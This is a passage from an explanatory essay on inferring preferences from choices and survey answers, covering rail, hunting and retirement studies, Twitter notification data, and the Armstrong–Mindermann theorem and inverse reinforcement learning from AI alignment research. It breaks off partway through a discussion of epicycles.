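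The combined figure of 560 yen is much nearer the figure from the survey, which supplied 434 of the 689 choices. None of the three figures is precise. Researchers usually want an estimate to be about twice its standard error before they trust that it differs from zero. The weight on travel time is only 1.7 times its standard error in the real trips, 0.6 times in the survey and 1.4 times in the combined model. Combining the data reduced the standard error from about 0.27 to 0.19, but the estimate shrank by more. The combined model was more useful for estimating the weight on time spent getting to and from the station. The survey alone implies that business travellers prefer this part of the journey to be longer, which is surely noise, but the combined model gives the weight a sensible sign.

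The constant for rail also differed in the combined model, at 1.40 for the real trips and 0.91 for the survey. Morikawa and colleagues note that this could be due to bias in the answers or to the sample, because the survey data came only from bus and car passengers, who may well like trains less than rail passengers do. The constant absorbs both effects, so its size is not a measure of hypothetical bias.

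The model puts rail's current share of trips at 73.5%, and the observed share was 73.6%. This agreement is not evidence that the model is right, because any logit model with a full set of constants fitted to the real choices would achieve it. To maximise the log-likelihood, the computer has to adjust the constant for each way of travelling until

Σ_n [d_n(i) − P_n(i)] = 0

where d_n(i) is 1 if person n chose option i and 0 otherwise, and P_n(i) is the probability that the model gives to that choice. In other words, the predicted number of rail passengers in the data must equal the actual number. The remaining tenth of a point probably arose when the researchers scaled the sample up to the population. A model with badly wrong weights on time and cost would match the current shares just as well.

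The forecasts for new services do depend on the weights. The model predicts that running 13 high-grade trains a day would raise rail's share to 77.4%, adding about 289,000 trips a year, nearly nine-tenths of them by people who would otherwise have driven. Making the trains 10% faster would add only 0.2 percentage points, or about 12,000 trips. This is partly because the researchers wrote the utility function so that travel time has no weight on non-business trips. In the model, a family going on holiday is no more likely to take the train if it arrives in half the time.

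The forecast for better carriages relies on the survey. With a coefficient of 0.520, the extra high-grade trains are worth as much to a leisure traveller as a fare cut of about 1,800 yen. If bus and car passengers exaggerated the appeal of better carriages, the forecast includes that exaggeration, because the researchers discarded the survey's constants as bias but kept this term as a preference.

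### How much noisier surveys are

The scale parameter in the rail study was 1.33, which would make the survey answers slightly less noisy than the real trips, though the difference from 1 was not statistically significant. In *A Unified Mixed Logit Framework for Modeling Revealed and Stated Preferences*, Bhat and Castelar see no theoretical reason for either source to be noisier. Noise in real choices includes the analyst's errors in measuring journey times and prices, which a survey avoids by giving respondents those figures. Survey answers have other sources of noise, including the experimental design and whatever the scenario leaves out.

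A recent Canadian study had much noisier survey answers. Alsaleh, Farooq and Patterson (2026), in *Mobility Behaviour of Immigrants in Canada*, tracked 100 people in Toronto and Montreal with a phone app and used about 14,500 of their trips. They also used the app to ask participants whether they would switch to another way of travelling on a similar future trip, which produced 622 survey choices. The scale parameter was about 0.3 in both of their combined models. At that scale, a traveller who would choose one option over another 90% of the time in real life would choose it only about 66% of the time in the survey.

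The scale parameter can allow for noise, which scatters answers in all directions, but changing the scale won't remove a bias that pushes answers one way. Alsaleh and colleagues nonetheless describe a scale below 1 as consistent with hypothetical bias.

Their study also shows that a survey may reveal little about a new option. Shared electric bikes and scooters appeared only in the survey. Their constant in the simpler combined model was −1.29, equivalent to adding about 16 Canadian dollars to the cost of a trip. Alsaleh and colleagues concluded that travellers have no inherent dislike of these vehicles, because the constant was not significantly different from zero. But respondents chose them only about 25 times, too few to distinguish a strong dislike from none.

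### Testing whether tastes are shared

Analysts can test the assumption of shared tastes with a procedure that Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere set out in 1993. They fit a model to each data set separately and then fit the joint model. The separate models will always fit at least as well, because they have more freedom. If tastes really are the same, though, the advantage should be small. The likelihood-ratio statistic measures it:

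LR = 2 × [(log L_real + log L_survey) − log L_joint]

If tastes are shared and the choices are independent, this statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution. Its degrees of freedom equal how many fewer parameters the joint model has than the separate models. With K shared attributes, the separate models need 2K taste coefficients, while the joint model needs K and a scale parameter, so there are K − 1 degrees of freedom.

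Without the scale parameter, a difference in noise would look like a difference in tastes. In the earlier example, where both survey weights were half the size of the real ones, the data would pass the test with μ = 0.5. If the survey weights had been −0.2 per dollar and −0.04 per minute, no value of μ could have reconciled them with the real trips. *Combining Revealed and Stated Preference Methods for Valuing Environmental Amenities* compared real and hypothetical choices of recreation site by the same people. Their tastes seemed to differ between the two kinds of choice when the researchers fitted separate models, but matched once the researchers allowed for different amounts of noise.

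Morikawa and colleagues do not report this test for the rail data, but their table contains everything it needs. The log-likelihoods of the two separate models add up to −420.43, and that of the joint model is −427.59, so

LR = 2 × (427.59 − 149.25 − 271.18) = 14.32

The separate models use 13 coefficients and the joint model uses 10, so the test has 3 degrees of freedom and a 5% threshold of 7.81. The statistic exceeds this threshold, so the test rejects shared tastes. If tastes were shared, a statistic this large would occur in only about 1 in 400 studies. The paper may contain a misprint, because the log-likelihoods it gives for models with no coefficients are off by exactly 1 when added up. An error of that size in the figures used here would still leave a statistic of at least 12.32.

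A more serious problem is that the 434 survey answers came from at most 114 people, most of whom answered four times. Someone who loves her car will rank it first in every scenario, and the test counts her answers as four independent pieces of evidence. With nearly four answers per person, it is quite possible that this inflated the statistic by a factor of 1.8 or more, which would put the true value below the threshold. The test is a reason to be wary of the 560-yen figure, but it doesn't prove that the travellers' tastes changed between the questionnaire and the station.

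Treating repeated answers as independent can affect the estimates as well as the test. In *Combining RP and SP data*, Hensher, Rose and Greene (2007) used data on real and hypothetical commutes in six Australian cities to compare the usual way of fitting a joint model with one that allowed for links between a person's answers and for differences in taste between people. With the usual method, saving an hour of travel was worth $3.81 by car and $5.85 by public transport. With the more flexible model, it was worth $7.87 by car and $4.77 by public transport. A planner deciding whether to build a road would therefore have valued drivers' time about twice as highly with the second model, even though both used the same data. The models differed in several ways, so repeated answers may account for only part of the shift.

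People's real choices can also influence their survey answers. Bhat and Castelar suggest that respondents may favour their usual way of travelling out of habit or to justify their choice, or may turn against it because it frustrates them. If drivers choose the car in the survey to justify having driven, their answers partly repeat the real choice, and agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it looks. The effect is hard to isolate because someone who likes driving will also choose the car both times, and an analyst who ignores differences between people will mistake this for an influence of the first choice on the second. Hensher and colleagues found no significant effect of this kind in the Australian data.

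### The moose hunters

Environmental economists long treated surveys and records of behaviour as competing ways of valuing nature. *Linking Revealed and Stated Preferences to Test External Validity* describes a move towards treating them as complements, which makes sense only if both reflect the same preferences. Tests of whether they do have had mixed results, even with the same data.

In one Alberta study, 271 licensed moose hunters reported their 1992 trips to 14 hunting areas and then made 16 hypothetical choices, each time picking one of two imaginary areas or no trip. The descriptions covered travel cost, the number of moose, crowding, road quality, access within the area and logging. In 1997 Wiktor Adamowicz and colleagues concluded that the real and hypothetical choices reflected the same tastes once they had allowed for differences in noise. In 2008 Roger von Haefen and Daniel Phaneuf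 reanalyzed the same data and rejected the hypothesis of shared tastes.

Von Haefen and Phaneuf's model accounted for unmeasured features of the real hunting areas, which can change whether the same hunters' real and hypothetical choices look consistent. For example, if the areas with the most moose also have the best scenery, a model that leaves out scenery will overestimate how much moose matter in the hunters' real choices, but not in their hypothetical choices, which involve no scenery.

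Both analyses asked whether the sample as a whole was consistent. Economists later used a latent class model, which allows some hunters to apply the same tastes in both settings while others do not. Nobody knows in advance who belongs to which group, so the likelihood for each hunter is a weighted average:

L = s × L_consistent + (1 − s) × L_inconsistent

Here s is the probability that a hunter belongs to the consistent group. The estimate was 0.51 in Alberta and about one third in a similar study of 532 hunters in Saskatchewan, so about half the hunters in Alberta and two thirds in Saskatchewan seemed inconsistent. In Alberta, the estimated loss from closing one hunting area was more than three times as large for the inconsistent group as for the consistent one, though several of the Alberta estimates were too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

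The model may overestimate the share of inconsistent hunters. It assumes that everyone in the consistent group has the same tastes, apart from adjustments for characteristics such as age. A hunter with unusual tastes may therefore fit the inconsistent group better, even if those tastes are the same in both settings, because that group's coefficients can take any values.

A failed test does not always matter in practice, either. At least two other teams of environmental economists rejected the hypothesis that tastes were the same in both kinds of data, but found no substantial difference between the values they got from real and hypothetical choices. With enough data, a test can detect differences too small to affect any decision.

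### Using survey answers to sort people

The joint estimator requires survey answers to reflect people's trade-offs accurately. The method of Méango and colleagues, whose study of health and retirement was discussed earlier, requires only that people who would behave differently also answer differently, however much they exaggerate.

Suppose that half of all older workers are keen to work and half are reluctant, and that poor health raises the chance of being out of work from 10% to 20% for keen workers and from 30% to 40% for reluctant ones. Reluctant workers make up 80% of those in poor health but only 40% of those in good health. An analyst who compares the two health groups will find that 36% of people in poor health and 18% of people in good health are out of work, and will put the effect of poor health at 18 percentage points. If she uses a survey question to separate keen workers from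 reluctant ones, she can compare healthy and unhealthy people within each type, then average the results with equal weight on each type, since each is half the population. The averages are 30% for poor health and 20% for good health, which gives the correct effect of 10 points.

The general formula does the same for any set of survey answers p:

P(out of work if health were x) = Σ_p P(out of work | health x, answers p) × share of everyone who gives answers p

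The survey answers determine only which workers are compared with each other. If every worker doubled her stated chance of retiring, the groups would stay the same and so would the result.

The formula gives the right result under three assumptions. First, among people of the same type, health must be unrelated to anything else that affects whether they work. Second, people of different types must give different answers, and a person's type must not change between the survey and the decision. Third, each pattern of answers must occur among both healthy and unhealthy people, or there would be nobody to compare. Méango and colleagues note that the second assumption could fail if, for example, a person with little taste for work is embarrassed to admit it and gives the same answers as someone who loves her job. The method would then put them in the same group, and more data would not separate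 them.

In the latest version of the paper, from November 2026, the researchers apply the method to Americans aged 50 to 65 who were working or looking for work in 2016. On average, respondents put their chance of working two years later at about 86% if they were in good health and 61% if they were in poor health. There is some evidence that the answers distinguished between types, because people whose health later turned out to be poor had put their chance of working 5 to 7 percentage points lower in every scenario, including those in which they stayed healthy.

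The estimated effect of poor health is 15.8 points from the real choices alone, 13.8 from the combined method and 24.2 from the survey. Only 879 people had both survey answers and recorded outcomes, so the combined estimate has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 22 points. This interval suggests that the survey's figure is too high, but it is too wide to show whether sorting people by their answers improved on using the real choices alone. For people aged 60 to 65, the combined estimate of 11.6 points is so uncertain that it is compatible with no effect.

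Méango and colleagues warn that the closeness of 13.8 and 15.8 doesn't validate the assumption about types. Adjusting for the answers would also have changed little if they had failed to separate keen workers from reluctant ones. Self-reported health is another possible source of error, because someone who has lost her job may be more inclined to describe her health as poor.

A survey and a record of choices often cover different people, so researchers can't match answers to choices. Méango and colleagues show that researchers can still narrow the effect to a range. They tried this on their own two data sets, treating them as if they could not be linked. With gender as the only characteristic common to both, the confidence region for the effect ran from about 4 to 23 points. This excludes zero but includes everything from a minor effect to one nearly as large as the survey suggested.

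### Inferring a hidden value from behaviour online

Online platforms have plenty of data on behaviour but rarely ask users what they want. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) tried to get around this by using Twitter's "See less often" button on notifications, which came close to a stated preference. They assumed that users never press it on a notification they value, and used the presses as an "anchor" to work out what clicks, replies and other behaviour indicate about value.

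In their model, each notification has a hidden value V, which is 1 if the user values it and 0 if not. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how an anchor helps estimate V. Suppose users value half of all notifications, and the ones they dismiss with the button are typical of those they don't value. If users reply to 1% of dismissed notifications, they must also reply to 1% of all unvalued ones. If they reply to 4% of notifications overall, they must reply to 7% of the valued ones, since the average of 1% and 7% is 4%. A notification that gets a reply is therefore seven times as likely to be valued as not, a probability of 87.5%, and the analyst can calculate this without having to decide how much a reply should count.

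The one-half is an assumption, but Milli and colleagues argue that it matters little because a different starting figure only rescales the results. In the example, if users valued 80% of notifications, a reply would raise the probability to 95%, and the stronger signs of value would still be the stronger ones. This is enough to rank notifications, but not to estimate what share of them people value.

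A more serious problem arises if dismissed notifications are not typical of unvalued ones. Many users open a notification to find out what it is before dismissing it. Suppose that users click on 30% of dismissed notifications and 20% of notifications overall. By the same arithmetic, they would click on only 10% of valued notifications, so a click would be evidence that the user does not value the notification. If they clicked on 50% of dismissed notifications, the rate for valued ones would be −10%, which is impossible.

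Milli and colleagues ran into both difficulties when they fitted models to three days of notification data from millions of users. A simple version, which treated all behaviours as unrelated once V was known, produced mostly negative probabilities. A better version accounted for users having to open a tweet before replying to it, but it still put the probability of value after a click at 32%, below the starting figure of 50%. The researchers then added two links to the model, so that clicking on or opening a notification could directly affect whether the user pressed the button. This raised the probability of value to 65% after a click, and from 57% to 93% after a reply.

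The researchers had a reason to add the links, since users were more likely to press the button after clicking or opening. One possible explanation is that users click to find out whether a notification is worth their time, as Milli and colleagues suppose, which would make a click a reasonable sign of interest. Another is that misleading notifications tempt users into clicks they regret, which would make a click a bad sign.

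To estimate how clicking relates to value in the final model, Milli and colleagues used different data. They compared notifications Twitter had sent at random with ones its algorithm had chosen, assuming that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. If users click more often on the chosen ones, the model treats clicking as a sign of value. They warn that this method is rough, because an algorithm trained to attract clicks will attract more of them whether or not users value what it sends.

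The researchers judged the final model by whether its results matched their expectations, for example that almost any engagement should count in favour of a notification and that some kinds should count more than others. They also suggest comparing its estimates with what users say they value when asked, but had not yet done so.

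## Why words and choices together do not fix a person's preferences

The Twitter researchers judged their model of notifications against expectations that could not have come from their data. A theorem from AI alignment research implies that anyone who infers what people want from their behaviour must bring in similar assumptions from outside the data, no matter how much behaviour they observe, even if it includes everything people say.

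### Planners and rewards

The theorem comes from Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person with two mathematical objects. The reward function R gives a score to every act in every situation, and represents what she wants. The planner p turns those wants into behaviour, and contains all her good sense, habits and biases. Together they produce her policy π, a complete list of what she would do in every situation:

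p(R) = π

An observer can at best learn π, and many combinations of a planner p and a reward function R give the same π, just as many pairs of numbers add up to 10. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because some planner would always produce that behaviour from that reward function.

Suppose the smoker's list has only two entries. She buys cigarettes at the shop, and she tells an interviewer that she wants to quit. Each row of the table describes a planner and a reward that together produce both entries.

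| What she wants | How she acts on it |
|---|---|
| To quit, and to say so when asked | She does what she wants, except at the shop, where a craving makes her do the opposite |
| To smoke, and to seem respectable | She always does what gets her the most of what she wants |
| To buy cigarettes at the shop and to say in interviews that she wants to quit, each for its own sake | She always does what she wants |
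| To avoid both of those acts | She always does the opposite of what she wants |
| Nothing | She follows a fixed list of responses |

The first two rows are the explanations most people would consider. Armstrong and Mindermann call pairs like the last three degenerate, and anyone can construct them mechanically from her policy π. Suppose the reward R_π is 1 for whatever she does in each situation and 0 for everything else. A fully rational planner, which picks the act with the highest reward, reproduces her behaviour exactly. A fully anti-rational planner, which picks the act with the lowest reward, does the same if the reward is −R_π. An indifferent planner produces π whatever the reward is, so the reward can be zero everywhere.

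All five rows fit equally well but call for different help. A friend doing the smoker's shopping should leave the cigarettes on the shelf if the first row is right and buy them if the second is. If the last row is right, the choice makes no difference to her. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the stakes by regret, the gap between the best result for the person and the result she gets. Without assumptions about the planner, any course of action has a regret of at least half the worst possible under some reward function. For example, if a packet might be worth either 1 or −1 to the smoker, a friend who buys it or leaves it could leave her a full point worse off than the best choice would. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to half a point, and the friend can't observe anything that would lower this limit.

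Offering her the pill that removes cravings would distinguish the first two rows only if her planner works properly when she decides whether to take it. If she takes it, she may want to quit, or she may want to look respectable to the person offering it. If she refuses, she may like smoking, or the craving may have influenced that decision too. Her response adds a third entry to the list, and each row of the table can be extended to cover it.

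### Why simplicity does not settle it

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this principle does not rule out the degenerate pairs, even though a list of responses to every possible situation would be enormous. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length K of the shortest computer program that writes it out.

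Take the simplest pair (p, R) that fits her behaviour. Applying p to R produces π, so a program for the pair becomes a program for π with a short addition. Another short addition turns π into the indifferent planner p_π with a reward of zero. It follows that

K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + c

where c is the length of the additions, which is small in any reasonable programming language. The list of responses is therefore hardly more complex than the best theory of the smoker, because a program can use that theory to generate the list. The same reasoning covers the other two degenerate pairs.

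Simplicity also fails to distinguish a set of wants from its exact opposite. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that responds to each reward as p would respond to its negative. Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, and the pair (−p, −R) is only two minus signs longer than (p, R). If the first row of the table fits the smoker, so does the theory that she wants to keep smoking and to avoid saying she wants to quit, but acts against her wishes everywhere except at the shop.

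The random utility model has this ambiguity too. In the logit formula, the probability of choosing an option depends on the product of the scale parameter μ and the utility V, so reversing the sign of both leaves every probability unchanged. Economists exclude the reversed version by taking μ to be positive, which means assuming that people tend to choose what they prefer. This is an excellent assumption, but it cannot be justified from choices alone.

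Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less convincingly, that the true pair is a good deal more complex than the degenerate ones, so Occam's razor would favour the wrong answer. They conjecture this because the true pair has to include detailed facts about bias, such as why anchoring seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. A good objection is that the same construction works in physics, where a theorist could replace the laws of nature with a single law that lists everything that ever happens, and generate the list from the real laws. Physicists nevertheless rely on simplicity with great success.

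The objection may well defeat the conjecture, but the near-ties remain. When two theories make the same predictions in every situation, physicists can use either one for most purposes. But it matters which theory the smoker's doctor uses, because the two recommend opposite treatments.

### What a statement adds

The smoker has told an interviewer which of her acts she disapproves of. Combining her answer with her choices does not settle what she prefers, because answering is also an act. She does it for reasons, in a particular situation, and the planner governs her speech as much as her shopping. Her answer is one more entry in π, which any correct pair has to explain, and all five rows of the table do.

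*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a general version of this point. If two possible worlds produce identical records of a person but different actions would be best for her in each, a procedure that uses only the records must behave the same way in both. If it picks the right action 70% of the time in one world, it can be right at most 30% of the time in the other. Whatever the percentages, its error rate is at least one half in at least one of the worlds, and more records of the same kind won't help.

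The paper adds that reliable declarations of preference can distinguish the two worlds. This is true, but an analyst must first know that a declaration is reliable. The smoker's answer can't show that it is reliable, and neither can a second answer in which she says she meant the first.

Statements are still useful once the analyst has assumed something about them. If she assumes that people are honest in anonymous surveys, for instance, an anonymous answer is strong evidence against the theory that the smoker only wants to seem respectable. Combined models depend on such assumptions. A likelihood-ratio test can provide evidence against the assumption that tastes are the same in both kinds of data, but it can't test the Japanese rail researchers' decision to treat the survey's constants as bias and the appeal of better carriages as a real preference, because reclassifying a term doesn't change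 how well the model fits either data set.

### Assumptions about mistakes

Inferring a person's preferences from their words and choices also requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, such as which behaviour counts as a mistake or which wants are likely. Observation alone cannot supply this assumption. Some normative assumptions are so modest that hardly anyone would dispute them, yet they can help a lot in identifying what a person prefers.

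The economists Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, give the example of a woman betting on a fair coin. If she bets on tails and tails comes up, she wins $1 with probability 0.45. If she bets on heads and heads comes up, she wins $1 with probability 0.55. After seeing six heads in a row, she bets on tails. Let q be the probability she gives to tails. Her bet makes sense only if

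0.45q > 0.55(1 − q)

which means that q is greater than 0.55. The true probability is 0.5, so she has made a mistake, and her behaviour has revealed it.

This conclusion assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her whichever way the coin lands. Without that assumption, she might just enjoy winning on tails after a run of heads. But she would also have to enjoy winning on heads after a run of tails, because she bets on heads then. It is far more plausible that she believes one side is due after a run of the other, which is the gambler's fallacy.

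Recognising the mistake also helps an analyst learn what she wants. Suppose that after six heads she chooses to receive blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads, and that after six tails she chooses the reverse. If she believes in the gambler's fallacy, she is choosing blueberries for the outcome she considers more likely, so she must prefer them. An analyst who insisted that she was making no mistake, and that her tastes depended on the coin, could not infer which berries she likes.

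Köszegi and Rabin turn this into a general method. The analyst makes a minimal assumption about preferences so that bets reveal beliefs, compares those beliefs with the facts, and then looks for a theory of the mistake that also explains behaviour elsewhere. This last requirement distinguishes an explanation from a correction that fits only the case at hand.

The method is harder to apply to the smoker. A researcher could offer her a small payment if she correctly predicts whether she will be smoking in a year. If she predicts every year that she will have quit, and is wrong every year, she has a mistaken belief about her future behaviour, provided she bet to win money and not to give herself a reason to quit. Even then, her mistake is about what she will do, and she could make it without wanting to quit. The method works well for the coin because a belief about the coin can be compared with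 an objective probability. There is no similar standard for how much a person ought to like cigarettes.

Standard economics also relies on such assumptions, even though it makes no reference to mistakes. Köszegi and Rabin imagine a person who always chooses cake over a painful death. Her choices are consistent with her preferring death when someone else imposes it and she has no choice in the matter. No choice she makes could refute this, because the supposed preference applies only when she isn't choosing. Economists are right to ignore this possibility as absurd, but they do so by assuming something about people that goes beyond their choices.

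### The error model as the main difficulty

In 2015 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion by setting the practical obstacles aside. He imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would say or do after any sequence of experiences. The observer has to find any reasonable representation of roughly what the person wants. Christiano calls this the easy goal inference problem and thinks it is still wide open.

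One reason is that a model can predict a person's behaviour accurately without showing what she wants. Researchers normally improve a model by making it predict better, but a perfect model of the smoker would predict only that she buys cigarettes every morning and tells interviewers she wants to quit. To serve her goals better than she does, a system needs information about which parts of her behaviour not to copy. The model of her errors supplies that information, so Christiano regards it as "the main affair". He doubts that describing how humans fall short of their goals is any easier than describing human behaviour completely.

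He accepts that the approach works in narrow domains, where people are nearly rational and a simple model of error is good enough. His example is driving, and later results support him. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers trade off factors like traffic, distance and scenery, and improved the quality of route recommendations by 16–24%. Few drivers want to get lost, so it is safe to assume that they roughly succeed at what they want. That assumption is much less safe for smoking, running a company or designing a city.

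### What inverse reinforcement learning can recover

The Google Maps project used inverse reinforcement learning, a family of machine-learning methods that infer a reward function from behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts with a reward and trains a program to pursue it. Economists separately developed nearly the same mathematics to study decisions such as when to replace a machine. Both fields usually fix the planner in advance by assuming that people maximise their reward, apart from some noise. This assumption rules out the degenerate pairs with irrational planners, but other ambiguities remain.

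Consider someone who is reading a serial online and decides after each episode whether to go on. An observer may not be able to tell whether she enjoyed the first episode or put up with it to reach the second. Add 2 points to the reward for reading the first episode, and take 2 points off everything she can do afterwards, including giving up. Her total is the same along every path that includes the first episode, so none of her choices change. In general, for any function h of the situation, an observer cannot distinguish the reward r from

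r′ = r + δh(next situation) − h(current situation)

where δ is the weight she gives to the future. In the example, δ is 1, and h is 2 after the first episode and 0 elsewhere.

Rawat and Rust describe a study of serial fiction by Lee and colleagues (2026) that removes this ambiguity by assuming that giving up is always worth zero. This rules out the 2-point shift, so the data determine the reward for each episode. The researchers used these rewards to examine which episodes a publisher should charge for. The assumption is reasonable, but readers' choices could not have confirmed it, since the shifted version explains them equally well.

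*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) identifies exactly which reward functions an observer cannot tell apart under each of the three standard models of behaviour, and derives the conditions under which a wrong model still leads to the right reward. Skalse and Abate expect that researchers will never fully eliminate either problem, except perhaps in very narrow domains. In experiments they cite, Chan and colleagues (2021) found that a wrong model of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the model becomes more accurate. This is encouraging for efforts to improve such models gradually, but to measure the improvement a researcher must already know the true reward, which is possible with a simulated person but not with the smoker.

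If people are rational, watching them in enough different environments can remove most of the ambiguity about what they want. Varied observations do not help in the same way when their rationality is also unknown, because the degenerate pairs match behaviour in every environment. Economists have met a related difficulty in modelling imperfect choosers. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) notes that for three such models, more than one version can fit even when the analyst has seen choices from every possible menu.

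### Building preferences from judgements

Armstrong's answer is to take the normative assumptions from the person herself. He starts with "partial preferences", which are judgements people make within their mental models of the world, such as that one outcome would be better than another or that some action was foolish. The smoker makes one such judgement when she imagines the taste of a cigarette, and another when she imagines climbing the stairs without coughing. She also has preferences about her preferences, such as wishing she didn't crave cigarettes.

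His research programme would collect the judgements a person makes, or would make, in reasonable situations. It would extend each to cases she hasn't considered, weight them by how strongly she holds them, and combine them into a single utility function. Preferences about preferences can change the weights, and strong ones can change the method of combining. Suppose the smoker's liking for cigarettes has a weight of 3 and her wish for healthy lungs a weight of 2. Simple addition favours smoking, but if her wish not to have the craving halves the first weight, the result favours quitting by 2 to 1.5.

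The programme assumes that researchers can find the mental models in a person, work out what they refer to, and measure how strongly she holds each judgement, which may require looking inside the brain. Researchers would also need to decide which situations are reasonable. Armstrong excludes judgements made under the influence of drugs or brain surgery, because people can come to endorse almost anything in the right circumstances. But the card trick with photographs of faces, a milder influence, also changed what people chose next, so researchers would have to decide whether to exclude judgements made after a trick like that or after a leading question.

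It is also unclear why preferences about preferences should overrule others. The smoker may have absorbed her disapproval of smoking from her family without thinking about it, and people can be both confident and ignorant about what they ought to want. Armstrong acknowledges that some of his choices are arbitrary, including starting with addition for most preferences. He aims for an adequate result because he doubts that an optimal one exists.

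He wants a utility function partly because it would be more stable than the contradictory wants it is built from, and easier to extend to new situations. If the programme succeeded, that stability would come largely from how the function was constructed, so it would not show that the smoker had stable preferences all along.

### How much a model needs to assume

The theorem would matter less if everyone made the same normative assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge what others want and where they are being irrational, and that these judgments often agree. The theorem applies to human observers too, so people who agree must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. Nearly everyone would agree that the woman betting on tails is making a mistake, and a model builder can take that judgment as an assumption without deriving it.

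People agree less in harder cases. A 1984 study by Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people a well-known puzzle about gambles, the participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. People also dispute whether 18-year-olds who begin a lifelong smoking addiction are successfully maximising their expected well-being, which Köszegi and Rabin treat as a question policymakers need to answer.

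A more systematic option is to assume that people make good use of limited time and mental effort. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest that this assumption, known as resource rationality, may avoid the problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified. It rules out a planner that always does the opposite of what the person wants, and it explains many apparent biases as sensible shortcuts, such as habits that save the effort of planning. The assumption also gives more weight to decisions people make after longer thought, which might favour the smoker's considered wish to quit over a quick purchase. But it is still a normative assumption, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise. Someone who thinks people are most honest when they act on impulse would give more weight to the quick decisions.

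Forecasters can avoid much of the difficulty. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem assumes that the observer can already predict the person perfectly, so it is no objection to using a combined model to predict how many people will take a train. The philosopher Daniel Dennett treats people as having beliefs and desires in order to predict them better. In *preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong contrasts this with his own reason for attributing preferences to people, which is to satisfy those preferences.

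A single study often has both aims. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the tax has varied too little to show how people would respond to a lower one. Rawat and Rust describe a study that inferred car buyers' preferences under the existing tax and simulated alternatives. It found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would reduce carbon dioxide emissions, raise more revenue from cars and leave most Danes better off. If Denmark made the change, officials could check the first two predictions against emissions and tax records. The third depends on the assumption that what people buy is a guide to what is good for them, which sales figures could not confirm.

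The alignment researcher Rohin Shah questioned whether a system that helps people needs a full theory of their values at all, in reply to Gordon Worley's proposal to look for values in the brain. Shah agreed that people are confused about human values, but pointed out that he and his friends share this confusion and his friends are still more or less on his side. Worley answered that friends are safe partly because they have little power, and that a much more capable system would take any error in its understanding of what someone wants far enough to do real harm. Shah did not think making a friend ten times more intelligent would be bad on balance.

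Neither of them had much evidence about such a system, but Shah's comparison shows that helping someone doesn't always require a complete utility function. A friend of the smoker can ask whether she wants company on a walk instead of a cigarette, and can stop asking if it annoys her. The friend still makes normative assumptions, for example that the smoker's annoyance means she wants the questions to stop. But these assumptions apply to only one evening at a time, and the smoker can correct the friend the next day.

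## When a correction is only an epicycle

An analyst who models what people want has to choose assumptions in advance. When one turns out to be wrong, the analyst usually adds a correction, whereas the smoker's friend can drop a bad assumption the next day. Armstrong argues that the corrections never end and are most likely to fail in unfamiliar conditions, where people need them most.

### A town with two kinds of weather

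Armstrong first asks why different measures of what people want ever agree. He considers four measures: choices, statements, regret, and idealised procedures for working out what a person would want after much more thought. In ordinary life they agree for good reasons. Someone who regrets staying in a noisy hotel will probably complain about it and book a different one next year.

In his imaginary town, which has only sunny days and snowstorms, air pressure, wind, cloud and temperature also go together, so a resident can use any of them to tell which kind of day it is. Then a rainstorm arrives, with heavy cloud but no frost. A resident would infer snow from the cloud but sun from the thermometer. Both readings are accurate, but the day is neither kind, so it is a mistake to ask which reading to believe about the snow.

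A model of human wants could face unfamiliar conditions in a world without absolute poverty, or in surroundings created by a powerful AI system. Armstrong points out that people would want such a system to change their surroundings, so its designers can't avoid the problem by keeping it in familiar conditions.

The methods fail in familiar conditions too. In 1919 some Chicago White Sox baseball players tried to lose, and a spectator who assumed that players want to win would have misread their mistakes. Witnesses lie in court, and people pay to be frightened by films. An analyst can add a rule for each of these cases, much as the townspeople could ignore their instruments at weekends if they knew that the instruments failed only then. But statements aren't unreliable on a known schedule, so people have to judge them case by case. They sometimes disagree, and a leading question can sway the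 person judging as well as the witness. The analyst therefore has to correct these judgements too, and those corrections rely on further judgements that also need correcting.

The argument is strongest as a claim about evidence. Analysts keep the corrections that work in familiar conditions, but many different corrections would work equally well there, so their success is weak evidence of which will work elsewhere. Worley makes the same complaint, comparing a synthesis of stated and revealed preferences to a set of epicycles that would crack when a comet came through.

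### What epicycles did

Seen from Earth, Mars usually drifts eastward against the stars, but about every two years it moves westward for several weeks. Greek astronomers modelled this with two circles. The planet moves around a small circle, the epicycle, while the centre of that circle moves around a larger one, the deferent. When Mars is on the part of the epicycle nearest the Earth, its backward motion around the epicycle is faster than the centre's forward motion, so it appears to reverse.

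An astronomer can put a second epicycle on the first, a third on the second, and so on. Hanson, in *The Mathematical Power of Epicyclical Astronomy*, worked out in 1960 how much this can achieve. If complex numbers stand for points in a plane, the position of a planet carried by n circles at time t is

z(t) = a₁e^(ik₁t) + a₂e^(ik₂t) + … + a_n e^(ik_n t)

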